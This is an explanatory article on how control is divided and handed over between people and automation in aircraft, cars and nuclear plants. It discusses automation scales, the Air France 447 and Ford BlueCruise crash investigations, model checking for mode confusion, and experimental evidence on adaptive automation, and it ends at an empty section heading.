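# Adjusting the level of automation in safety-critical human-machine systems

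## What it means to change the level of automation

In cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and remotely operated vehicles, a person and a computer often control the same physical process, and the split between them can change while the process runs. For example, a pilot may let the autopilot fly the cruise and then land manually, and a driver may switch off cruise control in heavy traffic. Engineers call such systems human-centred cyber-physical systems. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps over it. Research on changing that level began in aviation in the 1970s and has since spread to process control and cars.

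When a driver uses adaptive cruise control on a motorway, the car measures the distance to the car ahead and slows down if the gap becomes too small. The same car can sound an alarm if the gap closes quickly, and brake on its own if the driver does nothing. At any moment, it may leave the driver alone, warn, or brake. *What Level of Power Should We Give an Automation?* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow et al., 2024) treats the choice among such responses as a design trade-off. Its example is a lane-keeping system that pushes back on the steering wheel. Too much force can hinder a driver who is swerving round an obstacle, and too little can go unnoticed in a strong wind.

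This car illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Assigning the gap to the computer and the steering to the driver is a function allocation. When the driver presses the brake pedal and the cruise control disengages, the transfer of control from machine to person is a handover. The trigger is whatever starts the change. Here it is the pedal press, but it could also be a measurement of the gap or a prediction that the driver will react too late. Authority is the right to order, refuse or reverse the change. If the car signals the driver to take over, the time budget is how long the driver has to take control after the signal.

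Other terms concern the driver's mind. Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity, so the same stretch of road may impose a higher workload on a tired driver than on a rested one. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, shows how it can fail when a third car cuts in between the driver's car and the one ahead. The driver may believe that the cruise control has detected the new car when it is still measuring the distance to the old one. The driver then waits for the car to slow down, but it does not, and it collides with the new car. A system that should brake only when the driver will not must predict what the driver is about to do. The human model is the description of behaviour that the system or its designer uses to make such predictions. It can be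 as crude as a single assumed reaction time.

### Who does what, and when

The standard starting point for function allocation is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report that ten psychologists wrote for the US Air Navigation Development Board. In it, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) asked, "What should men do and what should machines do?" According to their answer, now known as the Fitts list, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. By this list, a car following another should keep its own distance,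 and its driver should judge whether a van on the slip road is about to pull out.

The list compares people with the machines of 1951, and some of its entries are out of date. Cameras and software in ordinary cars, for example, now perceive patterns of light well enough to find lane markings. Inagaki recounts deeper criticisms. Price and Sharit found the list overgeneralised and unquantified, and the engineer Thomas Sheridan pointed out that using it requires data about the particular context, which mostly do not exist. Sheridan wanted to keep the facts about what people and machines each do well but stop treating them as competitors, since they complement each other. The rival methods of the time paid even less attention to the operator. One automated everything that engineers could automate and left the rest to the person. Another gave each function to the person or the machine, whichever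 was cheaper.

All these methods decide only once who does what. Yet a person who does a task better than the machine in the morning may do it worse after eight hours, or under time pressure. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner. Its pilots typically handle both lateral and vertical navigation during take-off, may let the automation handle vertical navigation in the climb, often give it both in cruise, and may take back either one for the descent. A designer could allocate the two functions permanently in four ways, but none would suit every phase of the flight.

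William Rouse and his colleagues at the University of Illinois reached the same conclusion through practical work. In 1974, during a project sponsored by the US Air Force to bring artificial intelligence into the cockpit, they found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. The Fitts list did not help, because often either could have done the task acceptably, so there was no reason to assign it permanently to one of them. Rouse used the term adaptive aiding for the resulting idea that the computer's help, and the form it takes, should vary with the situation.

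Two years later, in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976) were turning the idea into an experiment. In their simulated cockpit, a pilot flew a mapped route with a joystick while watching dials for subsystem failures, each of which called for a checklist. They planned to measure pilots first without aid and then with a computer that helped according to a fixed rule, while they worked out what an adaptive rule might look like. The researchers treated the cockpit as a queue in which two imperfect servers, the pilot and the computer, handle tasks that arrive at random. They wrote that the allocation of tasks should depend on the situation and that the pilot and the computer should not interfere with each other.

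Treating the cockpit as a queue made it possible to calculate when to change the level of automation. For one common type of queue, the literature that Chu reviewed already contained the lowest-cost policy for a server that costs something to run and to switch: turn it on when more than *M* customers are in the system, and off when the number falls to *m*. If the customers are unattended cockpit tasks and the server is the computer, this policy gives a rule for when automation should step in and when it should withdraw. A real pilot may not behave enough like a server for the rule to hold, and the group was running its experiments partly to find the numbers that such a model would need.

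### Scales that count different things

The best-known scale for naming levels of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the simplified version that Inagaki reprints, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first. It then always informs the person at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person.

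The important step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the system acts only if the operator approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects. Inagaki therefore treats level 5 as the highest level at which the operator has final authority. The middle of the scale also gave researchers alternatives to fully manual and fully automatic control to study. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), note that earlier work had mostly treated allocation as a choice between those two, and that interest in intermediate levels grew out of the hope of keeping operators involved.

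A single number still doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. When one car follows another, radar measures the distance, a computer works out how fast the gap is closing, a rule determines whether to sound an alarm or brake, and an actuator presses the brakes. A system that only sounds the alarm may be as automated in the first two functions as one that brakes, but far less automated in the last. A committee of the US National Research Council applied the same reasoning to air traffic control. It recommended high automation for acquiring and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making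 the decisions, with automation limited to a few decision aids.

Carmakers and regulators use a different scale, from 0 to 5. Its current version is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is technically equivalent. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a successor as in preparation since August 2023.

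| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1, Driver Assistance | The system does one of the two, the driver does the other | The driver |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | The system does both under the driver's constant supervision | The driver |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | The system, under set conditions | A person who must stay ready to drive |
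| 4, High Driving Automation | The system, under set conditions | The system, which brings the car to a minimal-risk state |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

A level on one of these scales cannot be reliably converted to a level on another. Adaptive cruise control is SAE Level 1, close to the bottom of that scale. But it changes the car's speed without asking anyone, so its control of speed belongs at 7 or above on Sheridan's scale. The two scales also treat emergency braking differently. Inagaki puts a similar system, which warns a combat pilot of an approaching hillside and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not respond, at level 6 of Sheridan's scale. SAE International excludes emergency braking and all warnings from its scale because they act only briefly and do not perform any of the driving on a sustained basis. A car with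 only an alarm and an emergency brake is therefore at Level 0.

Levels on these scales cannot be converted into one another because they describe different things. A level on Sheridan's scale describes how much say a person has in one decision. The model of Parasuraman and colleagues gives a system four levels, one for each type of function, and averaging them would hide the differences between functions that the model is meant to show. An SAE level describes the roles that a designer has assigned to the driver and the system while a given feature is engaged, whatever the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still driving at Level 1. SAE Levels 3 and 4 also differ in who must respond to a failure, which Sheridan's scale does not cover.

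### Sharing control and trading it

Under shared control, person and machine act on the same function at the same time. Inagaki, who takes the distinction from Sheridan, describes several forms. The machine may extend the person's ability, as power steering does. It may relieve the person of part of the effort, as a lane-keeping system does when it adds a little torque to the driver's own. Or the two may partition the function, as when the driver steers and the computer looks after the speed. (Whether that last case counts as sharing depends on where one draws the boundary of a function. It does if the function is "driving", and it does not if steering and speed are separate functions.)

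Under traded control, the person and the machine take turns, and only one of them is responsible for the function at a time. Airline pilots trade control when they pass navigation to the autopilot and back. The machine must be able to do the whole function by itself during its turn, and somebody must decide when each turn ends. A machine that shares control by adding force can be much less capable, but it needs a mechanism for combining its input with the person's. Specialists still disagree about which arrangement suits driving better, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the matter as a debate.

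### Static, adaptable and adaptive automation

In static automation, the allocation of tasks between operator and system stays as the designer set it. In adaptable automation, the level can change during operation, but only the operator can change it, as with ordinary cruise control that has an on-off button. In adaptive automation, the system itself changes the level according to stated criteria. A simple adaptive element is a brake that comes on when the gap to the car ahead is closing and the driver has not reacted.

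Whether a change in the allocation of tasks is adaptive depends on the reason for it, as an example from Inagaki shows. Pilots flying north have programmed an automatic landing on Runway 01 when the controller tells them that a very strong south wind has come up and that they must use Runway 19. They now have to fly past the airport and approach from the other side, which adds at least ten minutes and takes them over mountains. Runway 19 lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so the pilots disengage the autopilot and fly by hand. This change is dynamic because it happens during the flight, but it is not adaptive, because it was not made to improve safety or performance or to even out the pilots' workload. They had to take over the task just when their workload was highest, whereas a scheme designed to protect them would, if anything, have shifted work from them to the automation.

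Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, quotes the requirements Rouse eventually set for adaptive aiding. Help should increase when the person's performance would otherwise become unacceptable, and interacting with the aid should become simpler as the task gets harder. The aid will quite likely have to start the change itself, because the person who needs it will be too busy to ask. Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Inagaki notes that many write "dynamic" when they mean "adaptive", and Prinzel describes adaptive automation as a system in which pilot and machine share control over changes of level.

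### Adjusting a design and adjusting a running system

"Adjusting the level of automation" can mean two different activities. One takes place at design time, when engineers compare variants of a system and choose which to build. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki did this for a nuclear plant's emergency response to a ruptured steam generator tube. Inagaki reports that they simulated the procedure at levels 5, 6 and 7 of Sheridan's scale. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7 gave the best result for the operators' workload, so somebody still had to decide which mattered more.

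Carmakers adjust levels in this sense from one model year to the next, for reasons beyond the driver's performance. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and Mercedes-Benz is expected to do the same with two of its models. Both are turning to Level 2+ systems. The industry uses this label, which is not in the SAE standard, for advanced systems that may allow hands-free driving while the driver remains responsible. At Level 3 the manufacturer is liable while the system drives, and buyers have not been willing to pay for the feature.

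The other activity happens while the system is running, with a particular driver in a particular situation and perhaps a few seconds to decide. Hajnorouzi and colleagues connect the two. They propose listing design variants, each with its own set of permitted actions (one might only sound an alarm, another might also brake), and testing each by controller synthesis. This method automatically computes a control strategy from a model and a specification, and proves that the strategy meets the specification in that model. The model has to include the driver, whose actions the controller cannot choose. The designer goes through the variants until one has a strategy that works. That strategy becomes part of the design, and the actions it prescribes depend on what the driver and the traffic do. The choice made at design time therefore determines how far the level of automation can change on the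 road. Since any model of the human mind is a coarse approximation, Hajnorouzi and colleagues offer the result as guidance for designers, not as a controller ready to install in a car.

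## How changes of control cause accidents and how designers look for them

Engineers tend to automate the routine part of a job and leave the operator whatever they could not automate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this can add to the operator's problems. She wrote about industrial processes that a computer runs while a person remains responsible for abnormal conditions. That person has to handle the rare, difficult cases but no longer practises on the easy ones. The rest of the time, they watch a system that seldom goes wrong, which is exhausting. Operators may therefore need more training after automation than before it.

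If Bainbridge is right, testing the machine alone is not enough. Even when every part of the machine works as its designers intended and the person is qualified and experienced, the two can still fail together when control should pass from one to the other. Official investigations of an airliner crash and two car crashes describe such failures almost second by second.

### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the end of the flight from recorders that searchers raised from the seabed two years later. Shortly after 2:00 UTC the captain left the cockpit to two co-pilots. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic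 thrust control. "I have the controls," said the co-pilot in the right-hand seat. At almost the same time as the pilots gained manual control, the flight computers changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which they no longer prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft (flying with the wings at so steep an angle to the air that they lose lift).

The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose and moved his stick rapidly from side to side. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague remarked that they had lost the speeds and were in alternate law. He also noticed that they were climbing and asked the co-pilot flying several times to descend. At 31 seconds the left-hand display showed a correct speed again. At 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot flying responded with full thrust and more nose-up commands, and the aircraft rose to about 38,000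 feet before it began to fall.

Ninety-two seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot on the left said "controls to the left" and took priority for his stick. The other co-pilot took priority back almost immediately, without announcing it. The captain returned five seconds later. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and it hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

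The stall warning was a poor guide during the fall. It stopped after 54 seconds, when the recorded speeds became invalid, although the stall was getting worse. Later, when the pilot flying rightly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who relied on the warning alone could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The BEA blamed a chain of events that began with faulty airspeed readings. The crew then made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, did not connect the lost readings with the procedure for them, and recognised neither the approaching stall nor the stall itself. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither co-pilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, which is very close to what Bainbridge described. The co-pilot on the left had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but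 made only nine landings, and he had flown the outward leg to get the recent experience his rating required.

The pilots had 46 seconds between taking control and the continuous stall warning, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 of those seconds, so lack of time does not by itself explain the accident. The pilots never worked out what the aircraft was doing, even though they had control of it.

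### Two crashes in hands-free mode

In Level 2 driving the person is responsible throughout, so an accident can happen without a handover. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers two such accidents. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph while their drivers were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gives an alert. If the driver ignores a series of increasingly urgent alerts, the car brakes.

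The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. A Honda was stationary in the centre lane of a motorway, and investigators could not establish why. The road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds he alternated between the screen and the road, looking at the road three times for a total of one second. Neither he nor the car braked or steered, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

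He got no alert in those last five seconds because any glance at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Under the reset rule, a driver could look at the screen about 96% of the time and never set off an alert. The timer amounts to a human model that assumes drivers are paying attention to the road if they have just glanced at it.

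The car failed to brake partly because of its design. Ford had set the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on but did not act. Ford told the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, that it would not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence at night at such a speed. The design therefore relied on the driver to brake in a situation that he was leaving to the car.

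He told the police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all," and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. He had owned the car from new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. The NTSB found that the probable cause was distraction, likely from the navigation screen, and attributed this to his overreliance on the automation. It also listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor.

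Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stopped car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Two people died. The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds, but a photograph from its camera, taken two seconds before the impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators seated a man in the same position in a car of the same model and had him look at a phone, the system classed his gaze as directed at the windshield every time. The car's radar and camera first detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence score of 0, while emergency braking requires a score of 5.

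The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence against the automation than the San Antonio crash. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit, and her speeding cut the time she had to see the stopped car from nearly eight seconds to about five. She might have crashed in an ordinary car too. But the monitoring system was meant to detect when a driver was not watching the road, and it failed to do so.

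### Five hazards

These accidents point to five hazards that a designer has to rule out:

- The person does not know who is in control, or what the machine will do next. On Air France 447, one co-pilot took priority back from the other without announcing it. A driver who has read the Mach-E's manual still does not know that the cruise control will not slow down for a stopped car at 70 mph.
- Control, or the warning that should prompt the person to take it, comes too late. In Philadelphia the car's software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. How much time is enough depends on how long the person needs to understand the situation, and for the crew of Air France 447 even 46 seconds was too short.
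- Both act, against each other. Shortly before the aircraft hit the sea, the recorders registered both co-pilots moving their sticks at once. That conflict was between two people, but a lane-keeping system that pushes against a swerving driver creates the same problem.
- Neither acts, as in both Mach-E crashes.
- Control switches back and forth. Within 27 seconds, about a minute and a half before the Philadelphia crash, BlueCruise went from standby to off, back to standby, then to a mode that requires hands on the wheel, and finally to hands-free. The data do not show whether the driver or the system made these changes, and the NTSB did not connect them with the crash. But the last change altered what the driver had to do with her hands.

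A remedy for one hazard can make another worse. If Ford had let the cruise control brake for every object that might be a stopped car, there would be fewer cases in which neither the car nor the driver acts, but more in which the car brakes while the driver can see that the object is a bridge and wants to keep going. Designers usually reduce switching back and forth by leaving a gap between the condition that starts a mode and the one that ends it, like the thresholds *M* and *m* in the queueing rule for turning a server on and off. A wide gap reduces the switching but also delays changes that the operator needs.

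### Mode confusion as a search problem

The hazard that researchers have defined most precisely is that the operator may not know what the machine will do next. A mode is a state that determines how the machine responds to events, so the same button may do different things in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the machine is in one mode and the operator assumes it is in another. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found 184 incidents of mode confusion in NASA's collection of aviation safety reports.

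In a well-studied example from a NASA experiment, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Air traffic control cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function, which levels the aircraft off at the chosen height. A little above 4,000 feet, the autopilot began levelling off and entered a special capture mode, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster, and this returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb with no altitude limit. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as they passed the altitude, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His explanation was wrong, because the function had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign that the aircraft had become vulnerable to overshooting was that the letters "ALT"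 had disappeared from a small window on the display.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how a computer can find such a sequence before a crew does. The method describes the machine as a set of states *S* with a starting state *s*₀ and a rule δ that gives the next state after each event. It describes the operator's mental model in the same way, with a smaller set of states *Q*, a starting state *q*₀ and a rule ε. The two start as the pair (*s*₀, *q*₀), and each event *e* takes a pair (*s*, *q*) to (δ(*s*, *e*), ε(*q*, *e*)). The designer specifies which pairs are consistent, meaning that the machine will do what the operator expects. Mode confusion is possible if some sequence of events leads from the starting pair to an inconsistent one. There are at most |*S*| × |*Q*| pairs, so if both sets are finite, a program can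 check every reachable pair. This kind of exhaustive search is called model checking.

The autopilot becomes small enough to work through by hand if its two climbing modes count as one. The machine then has three modes (climb, capture and hold) and a flag that shows whether capture is armed. It follows these rules:

- The arming button switches the flag on or off.
- If the aircraft comes near the chosen altitude with the flag on, the machine enters capture mode and clears the flag.
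- If the aircraft reaches the altitude in capture mode, or with the flag still on, the machine enters hold mode and clears the flag.
- If the pilot adjusts the climb, the machine enters climb mode.

The pilot's mental model has only two states, one in which the aircraft is going to level off at the chosen altitude and one in which it is not. Only two events change the state. Pressing the arming button switches between them, and reaching the altitude ends the instruction. This is a sensible simplification, since a pilot has no obvious need to know how the autopilot flies the last few hundred feet. The pilot's model is consistent with the description of the machine if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off exactly when the flag is on or the machine is in capture mode.

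With six machine states and two mental states, there are twelve pairs to consider. Three events are enough to reach an inconsistent one, and no shorter sequence does it:

| Event | Machine's mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects to level off? | Machine set to level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
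| Pilot adjusts the climb | Climb | No | Yes | No |

This happened in the simulator. Rushby's version kept the two climbing modes separate and let the pilot select hold mode directly. It led to the same sequence in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

### What the method found, and what it leaves out

The search was more useful for judging repairs. Leveson and Palmer had already studied this autopilot by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. When Rushby put their change into the model, the program found a new surprise. If the pilot selected hold mode during the climb, the autopilot disarmed capture while the pilot still expected it to work. After Rushby removed that effect, the program found a third problem. A pilot who pressed the arming button again during the levelling manoeuvre would think capture was off, but the aircraft would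 level off anyway. Rushby therefore made the button do nothing during the manoeuvre, and the program found no more errors.

That last repair assumes that the pilot knows the button is disabled. In Rushby's model, pressing the disabled button changes neither the machine nor the pilot's expectation. A real pilot who did not know that the button was disabled would still expect it to work, and the same surprise would remain.

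Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment. This produced many errors. They disappeared, at least at the moments when the pilot acts, once the cockpit had a light showing whether capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. Designers can use the same technique to check whether a display gives the operator enough information. That is the central question of Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, which also uses a modern autopilot as its example. Rushby credits them with describing an autopilot then in service whose displays could make it impossible for pilots to predict the effect of some of their actions. Better training in reading such displays would not help, because they don't show the information pilots need to make the prediction.

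The method has since spread beyond aircraft. Bredereke (2004) applied automated detection of mode confusion to a robotic wheelchair that shares control with its user, and Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, checked a person's use of a programmable device. By the time Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu wrote *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, there was enough of this research to fill a review. Model checking is appealing because it tries every possible sequence of events, whereas a simulator study with real pilots can try only a small fraction of them. However, it relies on a much simpler model of the pilot.

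Rushby's results demonstrate the method but are not findings about the MD-88, because Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot. The two further surprises are better evidence for the method than the original one, which was already known from the simulator. Leveson and Palmer had not reported either of the further surprises, though they had warned that their repair might have side effects.

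The mental model is the weaker half of the comparison. Specialists can't observe an operator's mental model directly, so Rushby proposes that they write a plausible one by hand, for example from training materials. Unless they deliberately add mistakes, the modeled pilot never forgets anything or misreads a display. If the program finds no errors, this shows only that the automation would not surprise a pilot who matches the model.

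The same check would have caught one flaw in BlueCruise. Suppose the driver's mental model is "the car brakes for stopped vehicles", and the machine's description includes the 65 mph limit. The search would immediately reach a state in which the driver expects the car to brake and the cruise control will not. Ford could then have changed the system or the manual. But this might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor, and the driver was barely looking at the road. Rushby acknowledges that the method cannot find problems caused by excessive demands on an operator's attention. Finding those requires a human model that describes where people look and how quickly they react, which is one reason to learn the model from data or simulation instead of writing it by hand.

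## Deciding whether a changing level is better than a fixed one

Every change of level can make the operator lose track of whether they or the automation is in control, so a designer needs a good reason to allow changes. The usual reason is that a fixed level forces a trade-off. More automation improves performance while it works, but leaves the operator less prepared to take over when it fails. Specialists call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Changing the level might partly avoid this trade-off, because the system can do more when the operator is overloaded and less when the operator has time to stay involved.

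### How strong is the trade-off?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote in 2014, which is the main evidence for the lumberjack effect. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within one of four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or if it automated a later function.

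Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts used ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by result, counting conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Then they calculated Kendall's τ, which is +1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

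| As automation increases | Experiments | Average τ | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no clear effect, 1 better |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |

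The benefit in routine work is the best-supported result. The average effects on workload and situation awareness are close to the usual threshold of statistical significance, and at least half of the experiments that measured them did not find the predicted change.

The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action. In these, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The analysts concluded that operators should keep some role in choosing actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

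Not every experiment fits this explanation. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people had lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer selected among the options. Having the computer carry out the actions hurt their recovery from failures, though this kind of automation helped them most in normal operation.

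Ranks also don't show how large the loss in performance is. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured it in seconds in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of the students, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups, the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts. The students with more automation did not catch reliably fewer of the conflicts the software missed, but they took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones they caught.

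### The dispute over professional operators

Most of this evidence comes from students who had practised a task for a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four show little sign of the trade-off. More automation improved routine performance in one, had no effect in two and worsened it in the fourth. None of the three that measured situation awareness found a loss. Only one of the four measured recovery from failure, and it found no effect.

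Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the effect among professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with varying amounts of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

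Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedure system helping the crews kept working, and a working system should help people manage a fault. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, and only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which plant parameters were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings of how far they were out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

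The objection about the valve is the most serious. It means that the nuclear experiment instead tested whether more help with procedures makes crews worse at dealing with plant faults. Designers need to know that too, and the experiment found no sign that it does. But the reply does not supply the missing evidence on professionals either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex real work is still open. The newer result from Griffiths and colleagues does not settle this, since they also tested students. For now, a designer can treat the trade-off as well supported for simple tasks and novices, and as a hazard to test for in a control room or cockpit.

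### Experiments on changing the level

Even if the trade-off is real, changing the level may not solve it. Griffiths and colleagues found that when a student's workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds that they would catch a conflict the automation had missed were lower by a factor of about 1.75. This is a reason to help overloaded operators, but a system that takes over when they are busiest may also fail then, when they are less likely to catch the failure.

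Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied the level of automation and changes in it together. The dissertation *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes the experiment. Thirty people controlled a dynamic simulation while watching a gauge as a secondary task. They worked with five levels of automation, alternating with manual control, and the automation was on for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 100% of the time.

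The level of automation accounted for much of the variation in main-task performance and situation awareness, on which the share of time under automation had little effect. The share of time was the main influence on how well people watched the gauge and on workload, which the level affected little. "Batch Processing", in which the person makes the decisions and the computer carries them out, was the best level overall, and 100% was the best share of time overall, but Batch Processing was not the best level at 100%. A designer therefore can't choose a level first and then decide separately how often to use it. The experiment is limited as evidence for adaptive automation because control alternated on a schedule rather than when a participant needed help.

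*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) directly compares adaptive help with static help. Sixteen young adults ran simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with one unmanned aircraft and one unmanned ground vehicle. They identified targets from the air, rerouted the ground vehicle when something blocked it, answered radio calls addressed to them, and pressed a key whenever they noticed that an icon on the map had moved.

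Halfway through a mission, the computer could take over identifying targets. In the static condition it always did so. In the adaptive condition it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes up to that point. In the manual condition it never did. The second half of the missions went as follows:

| | Manual | Static help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
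| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants noticed about 2.3 of the four icon changes in each half-mission with adaptive help and about 1.7 with static help, an increase of about 35%. Their workload was also lower with adaptive help. The difference in situation awareness was not statistically significant.

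The adaptive condition's advantage can hardly have come from giving help only to those who need it, as Parasuraman and colleagues claim, because nearly everyone fell below the threshold for getting help. When the radio task was difficult, the computer helped every participant in the adaptive condition, and when it was easy, the computer withheld help from three participants in the first round and one in the second. So in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. The statistical results did not change when the researchers left out the participants who had received no help. With a sample of sixteen, the difference may have been due to chance.

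The comparison with manual control is more convincing, but it shows the value of automation rather than of adaptation. Workload was 18.7 points lower in the adaptive condition than in the manual one, and static help alone accounted for 10 of those points.

### Johnson's meta-analysis

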